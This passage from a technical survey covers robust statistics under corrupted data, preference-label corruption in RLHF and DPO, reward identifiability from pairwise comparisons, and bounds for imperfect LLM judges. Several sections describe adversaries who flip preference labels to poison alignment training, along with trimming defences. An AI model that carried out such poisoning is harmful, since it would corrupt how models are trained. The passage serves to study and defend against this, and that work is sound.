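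The prescient adversary is no more harmful than the oblivious one, because the worst attack on a median is to put every corrupted reading on the same side of it, which requires no foresight. The malicious adversary can also remove genuine readings from the other side. With ε = 0.1, it can move the median to the 60th percentile of the genuine readings, compared with the 56th for the other two adversaries.

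How far that is in points depends on how densely the genuine readings lie around their median. Suppose any stretch of length *d* in that region contains at least a share *d*/*w* of them. If they are spread evenly over a band, *w* is the width of the band. The largest unavoidable bias in the median is then

*U* = *w*ε / (2(1 − ε)) for an oblivious or prescient adversary

*U* = *w*ε for a malicious one

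In the worst case, the adversary lowers the better option's median by its bias, *U*₁, and raises the other's by its bias, *U*₂. This reduces the true gap Δ to an effective gap of Δ − *U*₁ − *U*₂. If the effective gap is zero or negative, the adversary can give both options the same observed median. Because the genuine distributions are otherwise unknown, no algorithm can then guarantee more than an even chance of choosing correctly, even with unlimited data.

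The effective gap describes the worst case, and actual corruption may do less harm. Altschuler and colleagues note that if every option's corrupted readings come from the same distribution, corruption preserves the order of the options' medians. This holds when the options' genuine readings have the same shape, but it can fail when they don't. For example, one option's scores might be spread evenly over 40 points around 50, and another's over 2 points around 51. If a tenth of the readings for each become very high, the first median rises to 52.2 and the second only to 51.1, which reverses their order.

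### An example with two options

Suppose scores run from 0 to 100, ε is 0.1, and each option's genuine scores are spread evenly over a 20-point band. Option A's band runs from 40 to 60 and option B's from 44 to 64, so their centres are 50 and 54.

Corruption can put A's observed mean anywhere from 45 to 55 and B's anywhere from 48.6 to 58.6. These ranges overlap, so the worse option may have the higher observed mean. But corruption moves each median by at most 20 × 0.1/1.8, or about 1.1 points, so A's observed median lies between 48.9 and 51.1 and B's between 52.9 and 55.1. This leaves an effective gap of about 1.8, so the learner can always find the better option by comparing medians.

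This relies on the genuine scores being dense around their median. If they were spread over 40 points, each median could move by 2.2 points and the effective gap would be −0.4. To bound the mean, the learner had to know only the limits of the scale, but here it also has to know something about the genuine scores, which it never sees separately from the corrupted ones.

If the centres were 50 and 52, even knowing the exact shape of the genuine scores' distribution would not help tell the options apart. The adversary could place corrupted scores just outside each band so that both options' scores spread evenly from 40 to 62.2. The options would then have the same distribution of scores, not only the same median.

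A malicious adversary can hide even the original gap of four points. One in five of A's genuine scores is below 44, and the adversary replaces half of these with scores between 60 and 64. It then replaces half of B's scores above 60 with scores between 40 and 44. This corrupts only a tenth of each option's scores but makes the two distributions identical. The formula also gives an effective gap of zero, since each bias is 2 points. Telling the options apart therefore requires knowing whether errors depend on the genuine score, as well as how common they are.

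### How many readings the learner needs

With enough readings, the observed median comes within *U* plus a small sampling error of the true median. For the oblivious or prescient adversary in the example, about 4,400 readings of each option are enough to choose correctly with 95 per cent probability, according to Altschuler and colleagues' bound. Without corruption, the bound gives about 880, because the gap is 4 rather than 1.8.

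With many options, the simplest algorithm samples all of them equally and picks the one with the highest median. Successive elimination is better because it stops sampling weak options early. After an initial batch of readings, it repeatedly updates the medians and drops every option whose median is below the highest by more than twice the current sampling error. This threshold needs no allowance for bias, because bias alone cannot put the best option behind when the effective gaps are positive. If one of those gaps is negative, the algorithm can discard the best option without any sign of a mistake.

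The number of readings spent on each inferior option is roughly proportional to one over the square of its effective gap. Altschuler and colleagues prove that on some problems no algorithm can improve on this by more than a logarithmic factor. They start from a problem without corruption that is known to be hard, and treat its readings as corrupted readings from options that are further apart. An algorithm that handles corruption must therefore also solve the original problem, so it needs at least as many readings as that problem requires.

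Some faster algorithms for clean data do not carry over to corrupted data. On clean data, they can lose the best option as long as one almost as good survives, because the small losses add up to a small total. Under corruption, each such replacement can add another two biases to the loss. Altschuler and colleagues also concede that *w*, the limit on how thinly the readings are spread, would be hard or even impossible to estimate in practice.

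### Returning to the mean

The option with the highest median may not have the highest mean. An answer that gets 7 from 60 per cent of raters and 0 from the rest has a median of 7 and a mean of 4.2, so it has a higher median but a lower mean than an answer that always gets 6. The theory of the median also excludes rewards that can only be 0 or 1, whose median jumps from 0 to 1 when the acceptance rate rises past 50 per cent.

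In *Mean-based Best Arm Identification in Stochastic Bandits under Reward Contamination*, Mukherjee, Chen and colleagues (2021) return to the usual goal of finding the highest mean. They assume an oblivious adversary, positive effective gaps and sub-Gaussian rewards, so extreme genuine readings are about as rare as under a bell curve. Their algorithms use a trimmed mean, which drops the highest and lowest readings and averages the rest. Their guarantee is stated for dropping a share ε/2 at each end, but if all the corrupted readings are very high, half of them would stay in the average. Dropping slightly more than ε at each end avoids this problem.

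The remaining bias is of order σε√ln(1/ε), where σ measures the spread of the genuine readings, and no estimator can improve on that order for all sub-Gaussian rewards. The bias is larger if the learner knows only that the variance is finite. The trimmed mean in *Corruption-Tolerant Asynchronous Q-Learning with Near-Optimal Rates* (2025) has an error term of order σ√ε, which cannot be made much smaller. Suppose ε is 0.01, and 99 per cent of readings are 0 while the rest are 10. The learner cannot tell whether the tens are corrupt and the true mean is 0, or the tens are genuine and the mean is 0.1, with a standard deviation of about 1.

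The table gives the bias in units of the spread, leaving out constant factors. The first row is for the median and the others are for the mean.

| What the learner knows about genuine readings | Order of the bias | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| They are dense around the median | ε | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| They are sub-Gaussian | ε√ln(1/ε) | 0.02 | 0.15 |
| They have finite variance | √ε | 0.10 | 0.32 |

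Mukherjee and colleagues tested two algorithms on simulated bell-shaped rewards, ratings of cartoon captions and measurements of drug activity, with ε = 0.1. The one that concentrates on the two options that are hardest to separate needed the fewest readings in every test, but it used narrower margins of error than the theory supports. With margins that the theory supports, their version of successive elimination did better. The older median-based method slightly outperformed that version on the simulated rewards.

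### Corrupted preference labels

Much of the data for training language models consists of pairs of responses, with a label showing which one a person preferred. *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment* (2025) applies the contamination model to these labels and notes that more than 20 per cent of them may be wrong. If many people labelled the same pair and ε were 0.2, one response would need over 60 per cent of the observed votes to prove a genuine majority, or over 70 per cent if the corruption could target particular votes.

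Most pairs have only one label, though, so the learner has no set of labels to trim. It also can't reliably identify the wrong labels. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) gives the lowest possible error rate for deciding whether a single label was flipped, when flipped and unflipped are equally likely beforehand. If the better response would normally win 73 per cent of comparisons, the error rate is 27 per cent, even for a learner that already knows the true rewards. If the two responses are equally good, it is 50 per cent.

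A learner can do much better if it knows how labels are flipped, and not just how many. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) uses features of each pair to model the chance that its label is flipped. If this flipping model is correct, training on unlimited flipped data gives the same result as training on clean data. But the method is only guaranteed to learn the flipping model if it starts from an accurate reward model, which corrupted labels make hard to obtain.

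When only the share of bad labels is known, the guarantees contain an error that more data does not remove. *SquareχPO* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) bounds the regret of a model trained on *n* labelled pairs by a constant times the sum of two terms, one that shrinks as 1/√*n* and one equal to √ε, where ε is the share of corrupted labels. Cutting ε to a quarter of its value therefore only halves the second term. This is an upper bound, and Zhou and colleagues believe a better analysis could improve its dependence on ε.

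Their results also show how known and unknown errors interact. Some systems flip labels at random to protect the raters' privacy. If they flip 27 per cent, the learner can correct the average by multiplying the labels, coded as +1 and −1, by about 2.2. This correction requires only extra data. But if an adversary corrupts labels after the deliberate flips, the multiplication magnifies the corruption too, and the permanent term grows by a factor of about 1.5. *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment* (Zhou, Wu and Orabona, 2025) allows for an adversary who inspects all the data before choosing which labels to change. In its bound, which assumes that rewards are linear in known features, the permanent term grows by the full factor of 2.2.

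*Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2026) considers a similar adversary for a learner that collects labels as it learns. The adversary sees each label before deciding whether to flip it, and the learner knows only the maximum number of flips. The learner gets one label per attempt at the task, so it cannot request more labels for the same attempt and take the majority.

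*Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) presents a defence for cases where an attacker may have flipped up to *K* of *N* labels. It applies to direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on labelled pairs of responses without a separate reward model. For a simplified class of models, flipping a pair's label changes its contribution to each training step by a fixed amount that depends on the two responses but not on the current state of the model. The learner can therefore calculate before training how much damage each flip could do. The defence removes the *K* pairs whose flips could do the most damage, without trying to guess which labels the attacker flipped.

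Yang and colleagues bound how far the resulting model can be from one trained on all the clean data. The bound holds for any length of training, but for a given share *K*/*N* it does not shrink to zero as training continues. It also does not prove that trimming helps. Without a defence, *K* flips can shift the average training step by at most the sum of the *K* largest effects divided by *N*. With trimming, the guarantee that the learner can compute in advance contains this same quantity, plus terms for the discarded clean data and the flips that remain.

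The case for trimming therefore rests on experiments. On three preference datasets, trimming helped most when the attacker had concentrated on the pairs with the largest effects. Reducing the weight of those pairs instead of removing them keeps more of the clean data but lets through more of the attack. Yang and colleagues' tests beyond the simplified class are preliminary and use small models.

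## Learning rewards from comparisons

People often find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to score either one. If raters never made mistakes, a learner could use these comparisons to rank the answers but not to measure how much they differ in quality. Raters make more mistakes when two answers are close in quality, so the error rate can indicate the size of the difference. To estimate the difference this way, the learner has to know how the chance of a mistake depends on it.

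The usual assumption is the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If the true reward of answer A exceeds that of answer B by Δ, the probability that a rater prefers A is

*p* = 1 / (1 + exp(−Δ))

Two equally good answers each win half the time. The better answer wins 73 per cent of the time at a gap of 1, 88 per cent at a gap of 2 and 95 per cent at a gap of 3. The learner can also run the calculation backwards:

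Δ = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*))

If A wins 73 per cent of a very large number of comparisons, its reward must be higher by 1. Some versions of the model multiply the reward gap Δ by a constant that measures how consistent the rater is. If this constant is unknown, the learner can recover the gaps only up to a common scale.

*When Your AIs Deceive You* states the general result for programs that act over many steps. The return of a run is the total reward from its steps. If the learner knows how often raters prefer each run to every other, it can work out every return up to a single constant added to all of them, because each choice probability corresponds to exactly one difference between two returns. That constant doesn't affect which run is best.

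For language models, raters normally compare responses to the same prompt, so the learned reward includes a separate unknown constant for each prompt. The learner can infer that one response scores two points higher than another to the same prompt, but it cannot compare responses to different prompts or apply a fixed pass mark. The constants don't affect GRPO, because it subtracts the average reward of each group of responses to the same prompt.

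### What perfect comparisons leave open

The learner may know the return of every run without knowing the reward for each step. Suppose every run of a task consists of writing a plan and then carrying it out. Rewards of 1 for the plan and 4 for carrying it out give the same return as rewards of 3 and 2, so the learner can't use comparisons of whole runs to tell these two reward functions apart.

Moving reward between earlier and later steps in this way is called potential shaping, and it doesn't change which behaviour is best. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues prove in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2023) that Bradley–Terry comparisons of whole runs leave only potential shaping and the rewards of steps that no run can reach undetermined. If raters also compare fragments of runs, including a single step against no steps, the learner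 can recover the reward of every possible step.

Adding a constant to the reward at every step can do more harm. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) point out in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* that the constant cancels out when raters compare fragments of equal length, as they usually do. But it can change which behaviour is best if some runs are longer than others. For example, a program that loses a point per step until it reaches its goal scores best by getting there quickly. If the learned reward is two points too high at every step, the program gains a point per step instead, and scores best by never reaching the goal.

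Demonstrations, in which a person performs the task instead of judging attempts at it, usually leave more of the reward function undetermined than comparisons do. Someone who always acts optimally shows which actions are best but not by how much. The learner can recover more if the person makes mistakes in a known pattern, with mistakes that lose little reward being more common. Even then, Skalse and colleagues show that it can learn at most the average reward of each action over what might happen next. An action that leads to outcomes worth 4 or 6 with equal probability looks the same as one that leads to outcomes worth 0 or 10. If the program later works in a setting where the second outcome has an 80 per cent chance, the averages become 5.6 and 8, and the demonstrations cannot be used to determine which is right.

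### A safe option and a gamble

Knox and colleagues give an example in which the learner loses information because raters make no mistakes. A program can take a safe option worth 0 or a gamble with equal chances of yielding *v* or −10. The gamble is worth (*v* − 10)/2 on average, so it is better only if *v* exceeds 10. A rater who compares the outcomes without error prefers winning to the safe option, and the safe option to losing, for any positive *v*. The learner therefore sees the same comparisons whether *v* is 9 or 11, although the program should take the safe option at 9 and the gamble at 11.

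Under the Bradley–Terry model, the safe option beats the win about once in 8,100 comparisons if *v* is 9, and about once in 60,000 if *v* is 11. Telling these rates apart with a 5 per cent chance of error takes about 63,000 comparisons. A less consistent rater would make the two values much easier to tell apart. If the rater responded to only a tenth of each gap in reward, the win would beat the safe option 71 per cent of the time for *v* = 9 and 75 per cent for *v* = 11, and about 1,400 comparisons would be enough.

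Noisy comparisons can therefore contain more information than perfect ones. Skalse and colleagues prove this for the Bradley–Terry model, but stress that the result depends very heavily on the exact form of the noise and does not hold for many other kinds.

The designer can also ask raters to choose between the safe option and the gamble before they see how the gamble turns out, which gives direct evidence about whether *v* exceeds 10. Knox and colleagues suggest that raters might instead judge each fragment by its regret, meaning how far its decisions fall short of the best ones. They prove that such comparisons determine the best behaviour even without noise. In the example, a rater who judges by regret would prefer a losing gamble to the safe option whenever gambling was the right decision. But the rater would already have to know which decision was right, which is what the learner is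 trying to find out. The regret model predicted people's choices better than the sum of rewards did in a simulated delivery task, but that task involved no chance outcomes, so it did not test this case.

### When one side always wins

If the noise is bounded, the rater's estimate of each answer's reward is within *B* of the true reward, and the rater prefers the answer with the higher estimate. As with scores, the better answer always wins if the true rewards differ by more than 2*B*.

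If the learner also knows that the errors are independent and uniform, it can measure smaller gaps. The difference between two such errors has a triangular distribution, and the worse answer wins a share

*q* = ½(1 − Δ/2*B*)²

of the comparisons as long as Δ is at most 2*B*. Solving for the gap gives

Δ = 2*B*(1 − √(2*q*))

With *B* = 1, the worse answer wins 12.5 per cent of comparisons at a reward gap of 1, 3 per cent at a gap of 1.5 and none at a gap of 2 or more. Gaps of 3 and 30 produce the same unanimous votes, so the learner can infer only that the gap is at least 2.

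*Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) gives an everyday example of this saturation. Raters almost always prefer a response without an obvious spelling error to the same response with one. They also almost always prefer accurate health information to dangerous advice. The votes split nearly the same way in both cases, although the second difference matters far more.

In the gamble, a win worth 9 and a win worth 11 are both much more than two points above the safe option, so the win is preferred every time in either case. Direct comparisons between the win and the safe option therefore can't tell the two values apart, however many the learner sees, even though it knows the noise distribution exactly. Under the Bradley–Terry model, telling them apart would take many comparisons but would be possible, because unbounded noise always gives the worse option some chance of being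 chosen.

Intermediate outcomes make the measurement possible again. Suppose there are nine other prizes, evenly spaced between the safe option and the win. Neighbouring prizes are 0.9 points apart if the win is worth 9, and 1.1 points apart if it is worth 11. The worse of two neighbours then wins 15 per cent of their comparisons in the first case and 10 per cent in the second, so the learner can measure each of the ten steps and add them up. Roughly 50 comparisons per step, or 500 in all, are enough to decide whether to gamble, with about a 5 per cent chance of deciding wrongly. The learner doesn't need to know the spacing in advance. If one prize always beats its neighbour, the step may be too large, and the learner should look for another prize between them. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the same ten steps reduce the 63,000 comparisons to about 1,400.

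The learner can measure every gap in a list of options if the pairs with split votes link all the options. If those pairs form separate groups, it can measure the gaps within each group but can only put a lower limit on the distance between groups. Some tasks may have no options between a trivial fault and a disaster. Comparing gambles can help here too, provided that the rater values a gamble at the average value of its outcomes. The safe option and the gamble in the example are only half a point apart, so the rater picks the better one 72 per cent of the time.

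Long chains are less reliable because the errors in each step add up. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove a related result for finite samples in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* Their upper bound on the squared error of the learned gaps is inversely proportional to connectivity, a measure of how well the training comparisons link the responses that the reward model will later be used on.

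They also trained reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four public datasets and tested every model on pairs from UltraFeedback. SHP had the highest connectivity to the test pairs and gave an accuracy of 78.4 per cent. HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF gave 74.0 and 74.8 per cent, although the gaps in their learned rewards were larger than SHP's. UltraFeedback's training pairs gave the highest accuracy, 82.2 per cent, with the second-highest connectivity and the largest gaps. Four datasets are too few to separate the effect of connectivity from that of subject matter, since the two with the lowest accuracy concentrate on safety and the test pairs are mostly general instructions.

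### What the learner must know about the noise

These measurements require the distribution of the noise as well as a limit on its size. The table shows what unlimited comparisons of A and B reveal under each of five assumptions. In the last three rows, the rater misjudges the gap between the two answers by at most 2 points, which corresponds to *B* = 1.

| What the learner knows about the noise | A wins every time | A wins 70 per cent of the time |
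|---|---|---|
| It follows the Bradley–Terry model | No finite gap fits | A is better by 0.85 |
| Each answer has an independent uniform error of up to 1 point | A is better by at least 2 | A is better by 0.45 |
| The error in the gap has median zero | A is better | A is better by less than 2 |
| The error in the gap has mean zero | A is better | A is between 0.86 worse and 2 better |
| The error in the gap may be anything within the limit | A is at most 2 worse | A is between 2 worse and 2 better |

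Noise has median zero if the rater is as likely to overestimate answer A's advantage over answer B as to underestimate it. The better answer then wins at least half the comparisons, so a majority shows which answer is better but not by how much, because the size of the errors may vary from pair to pair. A 70 per cent majority could come from a small gap in reward and small errors or from a large gap and large errors.

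If the learner knows only the limit on the noise, the two-worlds construction applies again, and the worse answer may win every comparison as long as the gap between the two answers is below 2 points.

The result for zero-mean noise may be surprising, since such noise averages out when raters give scores. Suppose answer A is half a point worse than answer B. In 70 per cent of comparisons the rater overrates A by 0.6 points relative to B and so slightly prefers it, and in the other 30 per cent the rater underrates A by 1.4 points. These errors average to zero, but A still wins 70 per cent of the comparisons, because each one records only which answer the rater preferred and not by how much.

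In *Time Will Tell*, Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2018) give the general result that a learner who assumes only that the noise averages to zero cannot tell from choice frequencies which option is better. They describe this result as well known among specialists. A bound on the noise helps somewhat. If A wins a share *p* of comparisons and the error in the gap is at most 2*B*, then A can be worse by at most 2*B*(1 − *p*)/*p*. This formula gives the 0.86 in the table, and the figure falls to 0.11 at a 95 per cent majority.

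Lopsided noise of this kind can arise when a person's attitude to risk varies from one occasion to the next. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues give the example of a person choosing between a sure payment of 1 and a one-in-twenty chance of 20. The person takes the sure payment 60 per cent of the time, but on average values the lottery slightly more, because on the occasions when they prefer the lottery, they prefer it strongly. An analyst who assumed symmetric noise would conclude that the person prefers the sure payment.

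### Response times

Alós-Ferrer and colleagues show that response times can replace some of the missing assumptions. People usually decide faster when one option seems much better than the other. Suppose a larger perceived gap always produces a faster decision, although the learner doesn't know by how much. The learner can then count the votes cast within each possible time limit. If A has at least as many votes as B at every limit, A is at least as good on average, whatever the noise distribution.

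This test would prevent a mistake in the example with the 70 per cent majority. The votes for A reflect a perceived advantage of only 0.1, while the votes for B reflect one of 1.9. The votes for B therefore arrive first, and the test gives no verdict even though A ends up with the majority.

If the noise is symmetric, the learner can also use response times to infer the order of two options that the rater never compared directly. If the noise also has the same distribution for every pair, the learner can predict how often the rater would choose each of those options over the other.

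Raters also differ in speed, and some comparisons take longer because there is more to read. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) therefore compares response times only within similar groups, such as the decisions of a single rater. It trains a reward model to put a larger gap between the rewards of two options when the rater chose between them faster. In tests on artificial data, it matched ordinary Bradley–Terry training while using 61 to 83 per cent as much data. The response times in these tests were simulated, and the experiments with language models used agreement between annotators as the sign of a strong preference, so the results provide little evidence of how informative real raters' response times would be.

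### Differences that raters overlook

Under the Bradley–Terry model, an even split of votes means that two answers are equally good. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, points out that the difference in quality may instead be large but hard to notice, for instance when one answer is fluent and subtly misleading. The same can happen when raters see only part of what a program did.

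Xing's model replaces the gap in the Bradley–Terry formula with

default + attention × Δ

where attention measures how strongly the true difference affects the rater's choice on this pair, and the default is any tendency to choose one answer regardless of its quality, such as a preference for the first one shown. The vote reveals only the total. A total of 0.2 may come from a gap of 0.2 with full attention or from a gap of 2 with attention of 0.1. If the defaults are unrestricted, any set of rewards at all fits the data. If there are no defaults, any rewards with the right order still fit, so the votes reveal the order but nothing about the gaps.

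Fitting the Bradley–Terry model to such data can even rank a worse answer above a better one. In Xing's example, A is the best of three answers and C the worst. A beats both B and C 60 per cent of the time, while B beats C 88 per cent of the time because that difference is easy to see. The majority prefers the better answer in every pair. But if each pair appears equally often, the model ranks the answers by their average share of wins, so it puts B first, with 64 per cent to A's 60 per cent.

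Pukdee and colleagues show that when no set of rewards reproduces the votes, training converges to the Bradley–Terry model closest to the observed frequencies, with more weight on pairs that appear more often. So the learned ranking can depend on which pairs the developer chose to collect. In their simulation, the predicted choice probabilities were still off by an average of 6.6 percentage points after 131,072 comparisons, compared with 2.8 points when the model was correct.

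Low attention also increases the number of labels needed, and with no attention, no number of labels is enough. For a true gap of 1 and a permitted error rate of 5 per cent, Xing's lower bound is 4 labels with full attention and 325 with attention of 0.1.

The learner can partly test the Bradley–Terry model, because the gaps it infers must add up, so that the gap between A and C equals the gap between A and B plus the gap between B and C. Xing checked this on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare the responses of two language models. After ties and pairs with fewer than 100 decisive votes were removed, the data covered 32 models and 15,001 votes. About 4.2 per cent of the variation in the inferred gaps did not fit any set of scores, compared with 2.5 per cent expected from chance. A discrepancy this large would occur by chance less than 1 per cent of the time.

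This is good evidence that the model does not fit these votes exactly, though the misfit is small. It doesn't show that attention is the cause. Xing notes that pooling different prompts and voters can produce the same pattern, and that the platform chose which models to pair. Passing the test would not prove that the rewards are correct. If raters favour a certain format by a fixed amount, the inferred gaps still add up perfectly, and the learned reward includes a bonus for that format.

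### Flipped labels in finite data

Some labelling errors, such as clicking the wrong button, don't depend on the size of the reward gap between two answers. If the rater's choice flips at random 20 per cent of the time, the better answer still wins more than half the votes, so the answers can still be ranked correctly. But a learner that doesn't allow for the flips underestimates the gaps, and shrinks larger gaps proportionally more. It estimates a true gap of 1 as 0.57 and a true gap of 3 as 1.22. Its estimates can't exceed 1.39, because no answer can win more than 80 per cent of the votes.

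This would cause the learner to fail in the safe-or-gamble problem. It would estimate both the win's advantage over the safe option and the safe option's advantage over the loss at about 1.39, whether the win was worth 9 or 11. A learner that knows the flip rate can correct the frequencies before converting them to gaps, but it must then detect extremely small differences between the corrected frequencies.

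In *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, Im and Li (2025) study how many labels a language model needs to recover the preference order. They analyse DPO and similar methods under two kinds of noise. One flips each label with the same probability, and the other makes errors more likely when the true gap between the responses is small. Their simplified setting has two possible responses, and the prompts form two clusters in the model's internal representation, with a different response correct for each cluster.

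With *N* labelled examples, the guarantee holds for any flip rate that is below one half by at least a margin proportional to √(log *N*/*N*). This margin shrinks about eightfold as *N* grows from 1,000 to 100,000. The upper bound on the share of new pairs that the model gets wrong is the same for every flip rate the guarantee covers, and it falls exponentially as the clusters become tighter. When the clusters are loose, the model needs many more examples to tolerate the same flip rate. At a flip rate of exactly one half, the model does no better than guessing.

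Im and Li also trained Llama-3.1-8B on datasets of statements that express particular traits. They report that accuracy fell at different rates depending on the structure of the data, as the theory predicts. The guarantee covers random flips and applies only to the order, not to the size of the learned gaps.

### Unknown variance and two anchors

Raters may disagree more about some responses than about others. One way to represent this is to give each response's perceived quality a normal distribution with its own mean and standard deviation. The chance that one response beats another then depends on the difference between their means divided by their combined spread. The better response gets 84 per cent of the votes when the difference and the combined spread are both 1, and also when they are both 10.

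*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) shows that comparisons cannot determine these means and spreads, because the choice frequencies stay the same if we add a constant to every mean or multiply every mean and spread by the same positive number. These changes are harmless for many purposes. In the gamble, they would shift or stretch all the outcomes together, so the better choice would stay the same. But the learner cannot determine how many points apart two responses are, or express a noise bound in points. Having few responses adds further ambiguity. Three responses provide only three choice frequencies, while four unknowns remain even after fixing the level and the scale.

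To fix this, Fang and colleagues also ask whether each response's quality exceeds a low threshold and whether it exceeds a high one. Suppose the thresholds are 4 and 7 on a ten-point scale, and that 98 per cent of judgements put the response above 4 and 31 per cent put it above 7. On a bell curve, 4 is then about two standard deviations below the mean and 7 is half a standard deviation above it. The 3 points between the thresholds therefore span 2.5 standard deviations, so the standard deviation is 1.2 and the mean is 6.4.

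The two shares determine both unknowns for every response, so the comparisons are unnecessary with unlimited data. The method depends on the bell shape and on the thresholds having the same meaning for every response. Existing datasets rarely contain such labels, so Fang and colleagues generated them from the scores of other reward models or of language models acting as judges. Systematic errors in those scores can carry over into the learned rewards.

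### Asking how much better an answer is

Thresholds give the learner some cardinal information, meaning information about the size of a difference as well as its direction. Whitfill and Slocum argue that training needs this information because improving a model usually involves trade-offs between prompts. They prove that no algorithm using only the direction of preferences can always pick the model that its developer would prefer. The proof considers two models and two prompts, with each model better on one prompt. Two developers may agree about which response is better on each prompt but disagree about which prompt matters more. The developers' comparisons are identical, so any such algorithm picks the same model for both, which is the wrong model for one of them.

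The theorem doesn't apply if the learner has repeated comparisons and knows the noise, because the learner could then calculate how large each improvement is. Whitfill and Slocum reply that saturated votes hide the size of large differences and that real datasets usually contain only one comparison for each pair. They also expected, from the Bradley–Terry model, that the values people stated for different improvements would follow a logistic distribution, and found that they don't. This point is weaker, because the model describes the noise in repeated judgements of the same pair and doesn't restrict how the size of the improvement varies between pairs.

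They instead ask how much a person would pay to replace one response with the other. Five people gave more than 25,000 such judgements, each reportedly taking 6 to 10 per cent longer than a plain comparison. Because the question is about a difference, a tendency to rate everything highly cancels out, as it does in comparisons. However, no money changed hands, and a person who overvalues polished writing would still overstate its worth.

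Whitfill and Slocum compared ordinary DPO with a version that trains on the stated amounts. In a simplified test, the algorithm chose between two models that differed on only three prompts, so the labellers could say directly which model they preferred. The version trained on amounts chose the preferred model in 90 per cent of 401 cases, compared with 83 per cent for ordinary DPO.

They then fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter language model on the real judgements. Both methods picked the preferred response in about 51 per cent of new pairs, close to chance. When pairs were weighted by the amount people would pay, the method that used these amounts scored 56.7 per cent and ordinary DPO scored 52.8 per cent. Ordinary DPO did better on questions of style, with 66.7 per cent against 55.6 per cent. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark that compares a model's responses with those of GPT-4, the share of wins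 rose from 3.8 to 5.9 per cent. The results suggest that stated amounts shift training towards the differences people care about most, but the gains on real data are small and come from a single model.

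## Measuring quality with an automated judge of limited error

Human judgements are slow and expensive, so developers often have a language model, called a judge, grade other models' answers instead. Suppose the judge only accepts or rejects each answer, and a developer wants to know what share of a system's answers are good. If a good answer has a true reward of 1 and a bad one has 0, this share is the system's average true reward. The developer can't observe this average but can observe the judge's acceptance rate.

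The judge accepts bad answers at its false-positive rate, and good ones at a rate that is higher by *J*, Youden's index. If θ is the true share of good answers, then

acceptance rate = false-positive rate + *J*θ

The earlier grader, which accepts 90 per cent of good answers and 20 per cent of bad ones, has a *J* of 0.7. Its acceptance rate overestimates the share of good answers for weak systems, because it accepts some bad answers, and underestimates it for strong systems, because it rejects some good ones. The acceptance rate equals the true share only when two-thirds of the answers are good.

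A developer who knows both error rates exactly can solve for the true share:

θ = (acceptance rate − false-positive rate) / *J*

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. If the judge in the example accepts 50 per cent of answers, the true share is 0.3/0.7, or 42.9 per cent. The correction works whenever *J* is not zero, but a small *J* magnifies errors in the acceptance rate. If *J* is 0.1, an error of one percentage point in that rate changes the result by ten points.

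### When the developer knows only limits

Developers rarely know the error rates exactly. Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026) prove in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* that without any restriction on the rates, the true share is completely unidentified. For example, an acceptance rate of 50 per cent would fit any share from 0 to 100 per cent, because the judge might accept half of all answers regardless of quality.

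Assuming that the judge is at least as likely to accept good answers as bad ones doesn't help, because a judge that ignores quality meets that assumption. Requiring a strict difference doesn't help either, because the difference could be tiny. Under either assumption, no matter how much data is available, a method that always reports an interval and is right at least 95 per cent of the time must report the whole range from 0 to 100 per cent at least nine times in ten.

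Numerical limits do help. Suppose the judge accepts at least a share *a* of good answers and rejects at least a share *b* of bad ones, and let *p* be its acceptance rate. The accepted good answers make up at least *a*θ of all answers, so *p* is at least *a*θ. The rejected bad answers make up at least *b*(1 − θ), so 1 − *p* is at least that much. Rearranging gives

1 − (1 − *p*)/*b* ≤ θ ≤ *p*/*a*

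with any end outside the range from 0 to 1 cut off there. For a judge that accepts at least 90 per cent of good answers, rejects at least 80 per cent of bad ones and accepts 50 per cent overall, the true share lies between 37.5 and 55.6 per cent. At the lower end, the judge accepts every good answer and 20 per cent of bad ones. At the upper end, it accepts 90 per cent of good answers and no bad ones. Chen and colleagues prove that for a judge with only two verdicts, this interval is exactly the identified set.

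Much of the interval's width comes from allowing for the possibility that the judge is perfect. If the developer also knows that the judge accepts at most 95 per cent of good answers and rejects at most 90 per cent of bad ones, the interval shrinks to between 40 and 50 per cent.

For judges that give graded scores, the developer can again learn more from the full distribution than from the average. Chen and colleagues simulate a judge that grades each answer five times, and use the share of favourable verdicts as the score. The average score is 0.568, and good answers are assumed to average at least 0.7 and bad ones at most 0.3. Based on the average alone, the share of good answers could be anywhere between 38.3 and 81.2 per cent, while the full distribution narrows this to between 47.9 and 78.4 per cent. It rules out 39 per cent, for example, because even if the good answers were the highest-scoring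 39 per cent, the others would average 0.35, above the 0.3 limit for bad answers.

In Chen and colleagues' real example, experts classed 65 per cent of 1,000 responses as toxic. GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, flagged 56.2 per cent. From the expert labels, Chen and colleagues cautiously estimate that GPT-4 flags at least 75.5 per cent of toxic responses and clears at least 82.3 per cent of the others. If these limits hold, the true share of toxic responses must lie between 46.8 and 74.4 per cent. The same labels could also supply upper limits on GPT-4's accuracy, which would narrow the interval to roughly 59 to 71 per cent.

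### Ranking two systems

A developer who wants to know only which of two systems is better may not need the error rates at all. If the judge has the same rates on both systems, the false-positive rate cancels when we subtract one acceptance rate from the other, which leaves

gap in acceptance rates = *J* × true gap

As long as *J* is positive, the system with the higher acceptance rate is better. The true gap is also at least as large as the observed one, since *J* can't exceed 1.

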